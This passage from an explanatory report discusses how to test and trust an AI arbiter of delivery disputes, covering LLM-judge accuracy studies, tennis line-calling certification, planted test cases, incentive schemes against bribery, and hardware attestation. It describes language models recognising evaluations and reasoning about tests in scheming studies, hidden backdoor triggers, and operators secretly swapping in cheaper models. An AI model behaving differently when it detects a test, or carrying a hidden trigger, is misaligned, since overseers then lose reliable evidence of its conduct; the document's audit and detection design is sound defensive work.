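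This separation is striking, but the success rate doesn't measure accuracy. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 87% of cases, although its labels matched the native speakers' only 76% of the time. In an experiment with strings of ones and zeros, a decision tree, a simple program, passed every challenge but labelled only 62% of the strings correctly. The West Frisian test also used labelled data, because de Wynter used 500 of the items to choose the prompts before testing on the other 515. The algorithm could show the buyer and the supplier that an arbiter is using the wrong criteria, but it couldn't show that missed breaches stay below 0.5%. It also needs an arbiter that will write new cases on request, which ordinary black-box access doesn't provide.

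### How well language models judge

Many new arbiters will probably use language models, and researchers have tested such models as judges on a large scale. In most of these studies, the model picks the better of two answers to a question. Handling deliveries is a different task, so the results can help the parties decide what to test, but they do not predict how an arbiter will perform.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They used three standard sets of questions, including MT-Bench, where the reference is human experts' preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They reported raw agreement with the reference labels alongside Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

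κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose that both the panel and the arbiter find no breach in 70% of disputes. They would agree by chance in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.64. An arbiter that always found no breach would agree with the panel 70% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

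| Model | Agreement and kappa, MT-Bench | Agreement and kappa, JudgeBench | Order bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85%, 0.51 | 96%, 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85%, 0.49 | 96%, 0.88 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84%, 0.46 | 81%, 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83%, 0.44 | 80%, 0.58 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81%, 0.41 | 65%, 0.29 | 0.192 |

When a model judges every pair of answers in both orders, its order bias is how far the share of verdicts for one position is from 50%. Qwen 3 8B's order bias of 0.192 means that it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

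The models' scores are almost the same on MT-Bench but very different on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not in the table, had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. A good score on someone else's test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge the buyer and supplier's own disputes. Chance agreement cannot fully explain the large gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although the paper attributes the gap to it. With three equally likely labels, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement figures leave out pairs that the experts called a tie, and if the kappa figures include them, that would account for much of the rest of the gap.

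Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent of the models that took the repeat test, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. It kept choosing the same position, so it was reliably biased. Repeating a case would miss this bias, but the contract's consistency test could find it because it also reorders the documents. Models can also be inconsistent, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini sorted 200 texts into categories twice at that setting and gave 193 of them the same label both times. That model would fail a contract that requires five identical rulings in 199 of 200 cases.

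Both the size and direction of order bias change with the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer it saw first in 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, the same model's order-dependent verdicts favoured the second position by 273 to 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight order bias on MT-Bench, but 794 of its 908 order-dependent verdicts on the summaries favoured the second position. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes one cause. The judges that took a control test with two identical plain-text answers declared a tie in either order, and order mattered only when one answer contained what looked like citations. A swap test on tidy invented cases might therefore find no order bias, even though document order affects rulings on real files where one company cites far more reference numbers than the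 other.

The old worry that these judges prefer longer answers has faded. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict in any of the 21 models, though they tried only one set of instructions. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that had it, so those models might perform differently in normal use.

Language models do best when they apply clear written criteria. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same decision rules to 21,600 responses about research integrity and agreed on 96.3% of those for which both gave a valid verdict. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000, and each pair of them agreed on between 90.5% and 93.2% of it. But Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid verdict on about 4.5% of the responses. At that rate, an arbiter would leave about 450 of the year's 10,000 disputes undecided, so the contract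 must specify who rules on them.

Legal judgement is harder to measure. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had legal experts score 50 mediations. The experts' agreement with one another on how satisfied the parties were had a kappa of only 0.344, and the models' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. This comparison favours the models, because the study compared each model with the majority of three experts but each expert with single colleagues. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that models taking the Polish procurement exam averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning, and that some cited provisions that do not exist. A test that scores only the ruling would not reveal these flaws in reasoning.

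When a second language model is used to check the first, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Arbel and Hoffman found that models from different companies disagreed on contract questions much less than people did, but models that learned from similar texts may share their mistakes. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as something to measure separately. If two models each err in 5% of cases independently, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, but if they always err together, the second model will catch none of the first's mistakes.

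Parties can also sometimes influence such judges through their submissions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this problem in legal decisions.

### Line calling in tennis

Professional tennis certifies closed automated arbiters by testing them from outside. Electronic line-calling systems decide whether a ball landed in or out, and they have replaced line judges at many large tournaments. To evaluate systems for elite events, the International Tennis Federation (ITF) and the main professional tours mostly compare the systems' output with an independent measurement of where the ball bounced.

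The ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) describes how to test these systems. Testers usually fire balls from a cannon three to five metres from the target, at five or more places on the court and at least ten times at each. Every ball must land within 100 mm of the line's outer edge, where errors are likely. Calibrated high-speed cameras record the true bounce to the nearest millimetre. For the highest class, Gold, the system's measurements may differ from the cameras' by no more than 5 mm on average for any line and 10 mm for any single bounce. The system must also call every ball correctly, except those that land within 5 mm of the edge.

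If the testers recorded only whether each call was right or wrong, fifty correct calls out of fifty would rule out only error rates above 6%, by the rule derived above. But they also measure how far out the system is on each ball, and a system that is never more than 4 mm out is very unlikely to misjudge a ball 80 mm from the line. An arbiter of delivery disputes usually returns only a verdict, so its testers need many more cases.

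After the cannon test, the system runs during practice matches, in the background at a tournament, and finally in live play with line judges in reserve. A Gold system that calls balls in real time may miss or wrongly call no more than one ball per 12 hours of play, over at least 120 hours. Hard courts, grass and clay need separate tests. A company whose system fails a stage must normally wait three months before trying again, which limits the chance of a poor system passing by luck after repeated attempts. Companies must normally report significant changes two weeks before using them in a live tournament, and the tennis bodies may then repeat the tests.

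There is also a short accuracy check that officials can order before a tournament. After 30 shots at three places, they calculate

score = 10 × (average discrepancy in mm + number of shots more than 10 mm out + number of wrong calls) / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of shots. A score below 10 passes, and otherwise the testers add at least ten shots at a fourth place. This formula has an odd consequence. A system with an average discrepancy of 5.6 mm and no large errors scores 10.2 after 30 shots and fails, but it scores 8.9 after 40 shots of exactly the same quality and passes. Parties who design their own score should check that it doesn't improve merely because the test is longer.

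Wimbledon replaced line judges with electronic calling for the first time in 2025. In a fourth-round match on Centre Court, the system made no call when Sonay Kartal hit a ball that was clearly long. The BBC's *'Human error'* reports that someone had mistakenly switched the system off on part of one side of the court for one game, and it missed three calls. The umpire did not know it was off, although he had called two of the balls out himself. After the third miss, he ordered the point replayed, and Kartal won both the point and the game. Her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, would have won the game if the system had called the ball out, though she still won the match.

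The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, said it still had full confidence in the technology's accuracy. It may well have been right, because a cannon test measures how well the system tracks a ball while it is on. According to KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*, the club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually.

The failure was hard to notice because the system makes a call only when a ball is out, so when it is off, it appears to be ruling every ball in. The delivery contract has the same weakness if it pays the supplier whenever the arbiter does not report a breach. The parties should require an explicit ruling in every case, keep the money in escrow until the arbiter issues one, and test what happens when they disconnect the arbiter halfway through a dispute.

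### Whether outside testing is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. An AI system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They may miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted to change the output. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Testers also cannot examine the parts of the system separately, and a language model's explanation of a decision often doesn't match how the model reached it.

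An auditor with access to a network's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards an error, instead of searching blindly. The auditor can also look for information inside the network. Five hundred name swaps might reveal no favouritism towards Brook, but it would be stronger evidence of impartiality if a program trained to read the network's internal activity could not tell the companies apart. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which can be useful even when the weights are unintelligible.

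*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the particular system being audited, works for any kind of program, and lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong, because the operator may run a different system after the test and some systems behave differently when tested.

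The disagreement is partly about what the parties want to know. Like Kroll and colleagues, Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The sampling bound assumes that future disputes will resemble the random sample. If they do, the parties can limit their average losses without looking inside the arbiter. The assumption fails when somebody can choose the cases. Suppose the arbiter finds no breach whenever a certain twelve-character code appears on the delivery note. A random sample of 3,000 old disputes would almost certainly not contain the code, and the bound would put the error rate below 0.1%. But a supplier who knew the code could print it on every note and win every dispute.

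Later work supports both sides. The order effects that appeared only alongside citations support the warning that results depend on which inputs the testers think of. De Wynter obtains a guarantee from queries alone, but only by making additional assumptions about the rubric and how a cheating evaluator behaves. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* defines reliability to include whether auditors can see what the surrounding program did when it could not read the model's answer. An operator could supply records of this without revealing any weights.

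The buyer and the supplier can test error rates from outside and still ask for more access where a hidden fault would be expensive. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to provide that access without leaking the model. Auditors could analyse the model remotely without being able to copy it, work in a secure room at the operator's offices under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors, or use protected hardware. With £50 million a year at stake, the buyer and the supplier could reasonably insist on seeing the documentation, the training data for delivery disputes and the operator's own test results. They could also reasonably insist that an expert search the weights and the surrounding code for triggers before the arbiter decides its first real case.

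## Planting known cases in live operation

A good test record predicts an arbiter's later conduct only if the arbiter behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. For about seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed their official emissions tests because their software recognised the tests.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators certify a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed cycle of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what three European diesels emitted on ordinary roads in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) called the cars only Vehicles A, B and C in their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019),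 later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and said the project received about $69,000 in funding.

The table gives the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road (range of route averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 |
| Passat | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
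| BMW X5 | Not tested | 0.05 to 0.41 |

Both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less in the laboratory. On the road, Thompson and colleagues measured the Jetta at 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat at 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed close to the limit except on a hilly rural route, which showed that a diesel car could be fairly clean in ordinary driving.

The engineers also checked for simpler explanations. They scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. They ran their portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat, and the two gave 0.015 and 0.018, much too close for instrument error to explain the gap. They then drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met it on some flat stretches in cruise control, so a road test confined to those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

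Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat might have too small a catalyst, or might inject too little exhaust-cleaning fluid so that owners could refill it less often. They did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised if a car emitted three or four times as much on the road as in the laboratory, but that a factor of 20 indicated a different way of controlling emissions.

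The road results led the federal and Californian regulators to investigate. In September 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that turned on the full emissions controls only during official tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' finding that the software's inputs, which included barometric pressure, "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were affected, with emissions up to 40 times the standard. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

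Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more clean results. An arbiter's operator could exploit the same weakness. If the test files arrive in one batch, carry last year's dates and have no money in escrow, a few lines of code could send them to an expensive, careful model and everything else to a cheap one.

### AI models that recognise tests

An arbiter built on a language model might also treat test cases differently from real ones, even if nobody programmed it to. Language models are trained on text that includes descriptions of AI tests, so they may learn to recognize a test.

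*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by giving 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. The study then calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

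These figures measure what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. The style of the transcripts also affected the answers. All the models in one part of the study rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

There is also evidence that models raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal.

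Telling a model that its work is real doesn't seem to be enough to make it rule out a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models instructed that they were dealing with real users still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being evaluated. The estimates rose when the material imitated the writing style of AI researchers. This gives the buyer and the supplier a reason to have the depot staff who write real delivery claims write the test claims too.

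A model that never mentions a test may still have noticed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between evaluation prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer reports that its own model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in real traffic, except in tests of attempts to break the model's safeguards. The developer acknowledges, however, that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

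Whether the arbiter recognizes planted cases matters to the parties only if it changes the rulings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models' reasoning about being tested could reduce their covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Nobody has run this experiment on delivery disputes, where a model has less obvious reason to behave differently when tested. But the parties can't rule out such a difference from test results alone.

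### Hiding the test in ordinary work

A planted case is a test case with a known answer, mixed secretly into the arbiter's real work. If neither the operator nor the software can tell which cases are planted, the arbiter can do well on them only by doing well on all cases of the same kind.

Suppose that the arbiter gets a fraction *q* of one kind of case wrong, and that the parties plant *m* independent cases of that kind. As in an announced test, it has a chance of (1 − *q*)ᵐ of getting them all right. The chance that at least one planted case exposes the fault is therefore

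1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

If the arbiter misses 2% of breaches, four times what the contract allows, then 150 planted breaches give

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The table shows how the chance of detection depends on the error rate and the number of planted cases.

| Error rate | 50 planted cases | 150 planted cases | 300 planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

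Planted cases can also reveal whether the arbiter gets worse after the first test. Suppose the parties plant 150 breaches evenly over each year, and the operator switches to a cheaper arbiter that misses 2% of them. On average, the new arbiter will first miss a planted breach after 1/0.02 = 50 planted cases, or about four months. In that time it will have missed about 20 real breaches, costing the buyer about £100,000. Planting twice as many would halve the average delay and the loss.

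A single error does not prove that the operator has broken the contract. An arbiter that misses exactly the permitted 0.5% of breaches will make at least one error on 150 planted cases about 53% of the time. The parties would do better to start an investigation at the first error and reserve penalties for the third, which such an arbiter would reach only about 4% of the time. If they waited for the third error before investigating, they would fail to investigate an arbiter that misses 2% of breaches about 42% of the time.

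To look for a gap between test and live performance like Volkswagen's, the parties can draw 450 cases from one pool, randomly choose 300 for an announced test, and plant the other 150 in live operation. Suppose the arbiter makes no errors in the announced test and six on the planted cases. If it treated both groups alike, all six errors would fall among the planted cases only about 0.13% of the time. Because the parties assigned the cases at random, they can reject the excuse that the planted ones were harder.

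### Making planted cases look real

All these figures assume that the arbiter cannot recognise the planted cases. If it recognises 80% of them and rules correctly on those, an error rate of 2% on real cases becomes 0.4% on planted ones. The chance that 150 planted cases will reveal at least one error then falls from 95% to 45%, and the parties would need about 750 cases to restore it to 95%.

The best case to plant is probably a real delivery whose facts the two companies privately agree on. For example, a lorry arrives at 12.40, both depot managers confirm the time, and the companies file a dispute anyway. The gate log, receipts and location trace are all real. Reusing last year's files with new dates would be easier, but the operator has copies and could search for matches.

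The planted disputes also need real money in escrow, since an empty account would reveal that they were planted. With 300 planted cases a year, each requiring £5,000 in escrow for a month, about £125,000 would be held at any time. The companies would agree in advance to reverse any resulting payments.

Someone must keep the list of planted cases. This could be a clerk who answers to the panel of arbitrators, chooses the cases from a larger pool that both companies supply, and decides when to submit each one. Before submitting any, the clerk would publish a commitment to the files and their reference answers, so that neither company could later pass off an embarrassing real ruling as a test or change the answer to a planted case.

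The clerk can also measure how recognisable the planted cases are by mixing them with real ones and asking several language models and an experienced claims handler to pick them out. If they do little better than chance, the disguise is probably adequate. The clerk should try different questions on each model, because a model may miss the planted cases only because the question didn't suit it. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to work well on one model could perform near chance on another.

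### Triggers that planted cases miss

In the detection formula, *q* is the error rate on cases like the planted ones. Suppose again that the arbiter finds no breach whenever a certain twelve-character code appears on the delivery note. If no planted case contains the code, *q* is zero for the planted cases and the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − 0)ᵐ = 0,

however many the parties submit. The arbiter might be giving false rulings in a fifth of real disputes and still have a perfect record. Volkswagen's software polluted by default and behaved well on a signal, so almost any ordinary drive could expose it. An arbiter with a hidden trigger behaves well by default and needs a signal to misbehave.

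The parties may be unable to find the trigger by trying many unusual inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that outsiders with only black-box access cannot find. Even if they could also query the original model, no realistic amount of computing would let them find an input on which the two models differ. The altered model will therefore be as accurate as the original in any ordinary test.

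The theorem shows that such alterations are possible, but not how common they are. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, hidden behaviour can go undetected even by an examiner who has the complete model and its training data. An expert who searches the arbiter's weights may find a crude trigger, but finding nothing does not prove that no trigger exists.

Copying real documents into the planted cases helps against a crude trigger. If the supplier prints the same code on all its notes, the planted copies will contain it too and will expose the false rulings. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that outsiders who have seen inputs that activate a hidden behaviour may still be unable to make a new one, so changing the arrival time in a copied file might be enough to disable the trigger. To catch such a case, the parties would have to check the ruling on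 the original file against evidence of what happened.

They can also make hidden signals harder to send. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input, which may disrupt a trigger without the defender having to find it. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise makes the model useless. For deliveries, a neutral clerk could retype each note into a short form with only the date, time, quantity and condition of the goods. This would remove a printed code and leave little room for any other, but the clerk would make some typing errors and leave out evidence that does not fit the form.

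### Ann, Bob and the till

Planted cases show the parties whether the arbiter works, and can also give the operator a reason to keep it working. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, introduces the problem with an example in which Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to count the till herself, hires Bob to count it each night and report whether it matches the bills.

If Ann pays a bonus when Bob reports a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays a bonus when he reports no mismatch, he will report none every night, again without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting.

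Rahman calculates the payments for a similar pair, a worker named Friday and a monitor named Robinson. To apply the calculation to the till, let *μ* be the probability that Ann leaves the money alone, and suppose 1 unit of pay would just compensate Bob for the effort of counting. Ann pays him 1/*μ* for correctly reporting a match and 1/(1 − *μ*) for correctly reporting a mismatch. If *μ* = 0.9, these payments are about 1.11 and 10.

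| What Bob does | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports a match | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always reports a mismatch | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bob does equally well by counting or guessing, whichever way he guesses. To give him a reason to count, Ann has to raise both payments slightly. If she raises them by 5%, counting leaves him 2.10 − 1 = 1.10 and guessing leaves him 1.05.

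Ann has to pay more for the rare answer because a lazy Bob would miss it. If she paid the same wage *w* for every correct report, Bob could say "match" every night and collect 0.9*w* on average for no work. Counting would earn him only 0.1*w* more, so *w* would have to exceed 10 to cover his effort. Ann would then pay more than 10 a night on average, compared with just over 2 under Rahman's scheme. But Rahman's scheme requires a large payment when tests are rare. If Ann took money on only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay Bob 100 for catching it, and Rahman notes that in practice there may be a limit to what anyone can pay.

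The story also assumes that nobody but Ann takes money from the till. If a waiter stole £20 on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob would lose his wage for honestly reporting a mismatch. The buyer and the supplier can avoid this by limiting the special payments to planted cases, where they know the answer.

Rahman points out that organisations already test human inspectors in similar ways. The US Transportation Security Administration has superimposed images of bombs on airport X-ray screens and sent testers through with weapons. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality in among its tasks. Rahman does not measure whether these tests made anyone more careful.

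### Paying the operator

Because an arbiter earns no wage, these incentives affect its operator rather than the software. The operator decides how much to spend on running, checking and repairing the arbiter.

Suppose that reading each file carefully costs the operator £4 in computing. The parties plant 150 breaches and 150 non-breaches among the year's 10,000 real disputes. Since the two kinds are equally common, *μ* is 0.5 and each correct ruling on a planted case earns the same payment. An operator that reads every file would get all 300 right if the arbiter is accurate, while one that guesses would get about 150 right and save £4 × 10,300 = £41,200. Reading pays better if the 150 extra payments total more than £41,200, so each must exceed about £275. At £280 each, the operator would gain £84,000 by reading and £83,200 by guessing.

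The £84,000 could replace part of the operator's ordinary fee, and it is small compared with the £50 million that passes through escrow. But it is only enough to outweigh the temptation to save on computing. A supplier's £2,000 bribe to hide one breach would exceed what the operator earns from seven planted cases. A bond, which the operator forfeits if someone shows a ruling to be false, provides the larger penalty needed to deter larger temptations.

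Payments for planted cases also help only with faults the operator can address. If a model misreads one supplier's handwriting, the operator can replace the model or send those notes to a person. The payments won't remove a hidden trigger that the operator doesn't know is in its model.

### When the secret leaks

Rahman acknowledges that his contract is vulnerable to collusion. Friday knows whether the owner has told him to work or to idle. If he tells Robinson, Robinson can report correctly without watching him, and both can avoid effort. Rahman notes that they need not share this information, and he gives different payments under which Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth for free. But he concedes that Robinson could still buy the information.

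In the delivery contract, the list of planted cases is the valuable secret. An operator with the list could read those 300 files carefully and guess the other 10,000. It would still collect its £84,000 and would save £40,000 in computing, so it could offer the clerk up to £40,000 for the list. The parties could split the list between two clerks, neither of whom knows the other's cases. If the arbiter did perfectly on one clerk's cases and poorly on the other's, the parties would suspect that the first clerk's list had leaked.

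In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) propose a different defence, which is to make it hard to guess how large a bribe to offer. In their model, an agent who has broken a rule can bribe the monitor who saw it. The monitor's employer later detects a false report with some probability, and the monitor then loses their pay.

Suppose, for example, that the supplier could gain £50,000 a year by hiding breaches, but would lose £100,000 if the operator reported them. The buyer has a 50% chance of detecting false reports, in which case the operator loses its fee for the year. If everyone knows the fee is £100,000, the operator will accept any bribe above £50,000, its expected loss. This is just enough to deter the supplier, because the bribe would use up its whole gain.

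Now suppose that a secret coin toss each year sets the fee at risk at either £100,000 or nothing, and only the operator learns which. A token bribe will succeed in half the years, so the supplier's expected profit is the £50,000 gain minus half the £100,000 penalty, which is zero. A bribe of just over £50,000 will succeed every year but leaves no profit. The coin toss therefore deters the supplier with an average fee at risk of £50,000, half of what was needed before. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the best distribution spreads the fee over the whole range from zero to £100,000 and reduces the average to about £31,000. When the penalty is at least twice the gain, as here, the saving is always more than 50%.

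The secrecy is hard to arrange in this contract because the supplier helps pay the operator. A neutral body would have to set the fees and pay them from a joint account. The operator must also be unable to prove to the supplier what fee it receives, or the two could agree on a price.

Random fees can also backfire. The calculation assumes that the supplier knows everything about the operator except its fee, but operators may also differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes. If most are very reluctant, a fixed fee may already make bribery too expensive, and lowering the fee in some years would only make bribery cheaper in those years. Ortner and Chassang therefore recommend starting from evidence about the existing scheme. They also show that the total number of reported offences is a poor guide, since it can fall because people are offending less or because they are bribing more.

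A New York police operation called Ampscam used a similar idea. Officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. Contractors could no longer tell whether an inspector would take a small bribe. Ortner and Chassang give no figures for the operation's effect on the quality of the work.

The supplier could also threaten the operator, for example by warning that it will take its business elsewhere if breach findings increase. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study an agent who can punish anyone suspected of informing on him. If the authorities investigate only after a complaint, the agent can infer from any investigation that someone has probably complained. The authorities should therefore sometimes investigate without a complaint, so that an informant can plausibly deny having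 spoken. The buyer could apply this to the operator's staff, who are likely to be the first to know if the list of planted cases has leaked. If the contract provides for a few surprise inspections each year on randomly chosen dates, an inspection that follows an employee's tip will look like any other.

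## Showing that the tested system is the one in use

An operator can pass the parties' test with one arbiter and then decide their disputes with another. If the new arbiter is worse, planted cases will eventually expose it, but in the earlier example this took about four months and cost the buyer about £100,000. The parties would rather find out about the switch before the new arbiter issues its first ruling.

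The most likely motive for replacing the tested system with another is to save money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to combine cryptography and AI, describes a provider that advertises one model but runs a compressed or smaller one to spend less on computing. An engineer could also make the switch by accident by loading the wrong file.

A commitment does not prevent this, because it cannot show that the committed file produced the rulings.

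### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Normally, whoever controls a computer's operating system can read and change every program on it, but an enclave blocks access even from the operating system. Most mobile phones have one, for instance to guard the face template that unlocks the phone, and recent server processors have much larger ones.

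Attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what is inside. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose that the supplier wants to check the arbiter before it submits a file:

1. The operator loads the arbiter's program into an enclave, and the program then loads the weights.
2. The hardware measures the program, which means that it computes the program's fingerprint with a hash function. The program fingerprints the weights in the same way. Call the two fingerprints together *h*.
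3. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. The secret key never leaves it, and the public key is *k*.
4. The supplier chooses a random number *n* and sends it to the enclave.
5. The hardware produces the signed statement *σ* = Sign(*h*, *n*, *k*), using a secret key that belongs to the chip.
6. The supplier checks the signature against the chip maker's published certificates. It also checks that *n* is the number it sent and that *h* matches the arbiter that passed the test. If so, it encrypts its documents with *k* and submits them.

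The random number stops the operator from replaying a statement that it saved before switching arbiters. The key *k* prevents the operator from keeping the tested arbiter running in an enclave for show while deciding the disputes on another machine. Only the enclave that made the statement can decrypt documents encrypted with *k*, and it can sign its rulings with the matching secret key.

The signature on a ruling can also cover how the ruling was produced. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, sign a hash of the model's fingerprint, instructions, inputs and output. Fingerprinting the weights of their three models, which have seven to nine billion each, took about a minute at startup. After that, attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time.

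If the arbiter's rulings vary from run to run, the operator could still use the dishonest lottery organiser's trick by submitting the same file five times and releasing the ruling it likes best, with a valid signature. A counter inside the enclave might not prevent this, because whoever controls the machine may be able to interrupt the enclave and restore an earlier state, which erases the count. Allen and colleagues describe systems in which enclaves on several machines keep a joint record to guard against such rollbacks. The parties can also remove most of the benefit of repeated runs by having the program derive its random choices from the fingerprint of the case file, so that the same file should always produce the same ruling.

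### What the parties have to trust

With attestation, the parties have to trust the chip maker, the secrecy of the signing keys and whoever has physical custody of the machine, rather than the operator's word about which program is running.

The chip maker could sign a false statement or help someone else do so. Allen and colleagues point out that the technical design does not prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to produce valid attestations. Two companies in a dispute over late pallets can probably accept that risk.

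Hardware flaws are a more ordinary danger. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can falsely attest that a program is running. Allen and colleagues describe a processor flaw called ÆPIC Leak, which let attackers forge attestations using software alone. When a manufacturer fixes such a flaw, the parties can refuse to deal with machines that lack the fix, because the measurements also cover the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine.

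Who holds the machine matters because enclaves mainly defend against other software. To protect much larger memories with little overhead, server processor makers gave up some of the earlier designs' resistance to physical tampering, and researchers have since published physical attacks on this hardware. The operator should therefore not keep the machine in its own office. A large cloud company with no interest in the disputes would be a better custodian. Recent research aims to add proof that the machine is a particular registered one in a secured data centre.

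The parties could also run the arbiter on hardware from two manufacturers and compare the results. A forger would then have to defeat both kinds of hardware, but a thief who wants the weights or the confidential documents would need to break only one, a drawback that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) note in *Attestable Audits*.

### The fingerprint of a program nobody has seen

Even with perfect hardware, the supplier's check is circular. The supplier has to know which fingerprint to expect and what kind of program it belongs to. The obvious way to find out is to read the program and compute its fingerprint, but the supplier needs attestation because it cannot read the program.

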